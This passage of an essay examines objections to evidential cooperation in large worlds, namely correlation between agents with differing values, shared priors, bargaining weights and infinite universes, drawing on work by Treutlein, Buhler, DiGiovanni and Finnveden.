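All of this helps Alice only if her choice is evidence about what agents with different values will choose. If she is correlated only with agents who share her values, she has nobody to trade with. DiGiovanni, who doubts that ECL can guide even advanced superintelligences, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

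In the 2023 essay *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim Buhler argues that agents whose decisions are linked to Alice's will tend to share her values. For two agents' decisions to be linked, they must accept the same decision theory, have compatible evidence and process it in similar ways. When two agents match this closely, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or design. Similarly, two animals that look and behave alike are more likely to be relatives than products of separate evolution. A common origin also shapes what agents want. Buhler published the essay with a warning that it no longer fully represented the author's views, and recommended DiGiovanni's version of the case.

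Treutlein's model can account for this objection, because doubt about whether other types cooperate acts like a lower probability of meeting them. In his case of two equally common types, suppose an agent of the other type is only a tenth as likely as one of Alice's own to decide as she does. If utility is the square root of resources, her gain from cooperating falls from 41% to 0.5%. With logarithmic utility and a billion units per agent, it falls from 93% to 8%. Trade can therefore still be worthwhile, but only if the first units of help matter far more than later ones.

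*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of replies to common objections, argues that weak influence over each agent can add up to a lot. In an analogy it borrows from Oesterheld, a box holds a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, so the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. This is a good reply to the objection that the correlations are too weak to matter in total, but it doesn't answer DiGiovanni's point, which is about proportions. A larger universe contains more agents who are linked to Alice but want different things, and also more who are linked to her and want the same things, so what she gives up for the first group grows along with what she gains from it.

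Buhler adds that even if Alice has such partners, she can't work out what they value, so she is more likely to waste her effort than to benefit them. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, replies that some actions are cooperative towards a wide range of values. Its main example is building advanced AI systems that are cooperative towards value systems other than their own, which might benefit many distant agents whose aims we don't know. This is a reasonable answer to Alice's uncertainty about her partners' values, unless nearly all of them share hers.

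### What counts as the same choice?

Alice may be able to feed a town and Bob to build a telescope, so it isn't clear which of his options corresponds to which of hers. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* deals with this by counting decisions such as "choose by this method" as actions. Alice and Bob can then both become more inclined to help other value systems, even though this leads them to act quite differently.

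The replies in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* likewise rely on a general commitment to do one's best for the combined values of everyone who cooperates this way. They assume that this commitment occurs naturally to many kinds of agent, that agents can bind themselves to it, and that they are all in similar enough positions when they consider it. One reader found these assumptions not totally implausible but was unconvinced, and called them "a huge crux".

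Moving to a general commitment makes it easier to believe that agents choose alike, but it postpones the bargaining problem. The agents still have to choose the same weights, because "combined values" has no definite meaning without them.

### Who is right about a correlation?

Before making a commitment, Alice has to judge how likely Bob is to make the same commitment if she does, and how likely if she doesn't. Only one of these conditions will come true, so she can never check her judgement about the other. Two agents could therefore be equally good at predicting everything that happens and still disagree about how their choices are linked.

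Suppose Alice thinks that making the commitment would leave Bob less willing to cooperate, so she doesn't make it. Bob would have reciprocated, but he sees no commitment from her and keeps his resources. Neither has seen a prediction fail, so neither has a reason to change how they think, and they could repeat this mistake forever. An agent could escape by occasionally trying the option it considers worse, but such experiments can also disrupt working cooperation. If Alice and Bob were in separate rooms, she also wouldn't see the result of her experiment.

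In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that agents who follow evidential decision theory will seek evidence about how strongly they are correlated with others when that evidence is easy to get and might change whether a deal seems worthwhile. This helps when evidence can bring the agents' estimates together, but for many of these questions such evidence may not exist.

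Reasoning about a correlation may also change it. A reader of *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* describes two agents who are alike except that one engages in ECL and the other doesn't. If the first decides to cooperate *because* they are alike, that decision may itself be a difference between them. The argument for cooperating therefore needs a correlation between the agents' entire decision processes, including their thoughts about the correlation. Treutlein acknowledges a similar circularity. Alice can't first settle what her choice reveals about Bob and then choose, because Bob is trying to settle the same thing about her.

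### A shared prior and an infinite universe

Treutlein's model assumes that all agents assign the same prior probability to each type, and that everyone knows this. He considers it a good starting point, but isn't sure how far ECL breaks down without it. Small differences between priors would waste little where frontiers are curved, but a civilisation's prior for kinds of mind it has never met could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Treutlein suggests two ways to relax the assumption, but leaves both to later work. Agents could have separate priors, or each could be confident rather than certain that the others share its view of the situation.

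The model also has a finite number of agents, though Treutlein thinks a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite. If Alice has infinitely many copies, a policy that earns each of them one dollar has the same infinite total as a policy that earns each of them two, so she can't identify the better policy by comparing totals. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* argues that infinity causes trouble for every theory of how to act in such a universe, and that several leading proposals for handling infinity do rank the second policy higher. One proposal compares the totals within a region as the region expands, and another weights each location so that the total stays finite. Treutlein also thinks it plausible that a solution to these problems would leave his conclusions intact.

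He is more worried about an infinite variety of values. The Nash solution multiplies together one gain for each type, which can't be done directly with a continuum of types. Weighting types by their prior probabilities avoids this problem. Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the types' gains, with each type counted in proportion to its probability, and an average can be taken over a continuum. Equal weights don't extend to a continuum in this way, because there is no neutral way to spread equal weight over every possible set of values. But the average is the same for Alice and Bob only if they assign the same probabilities to all those values, so a common prior matters even more.
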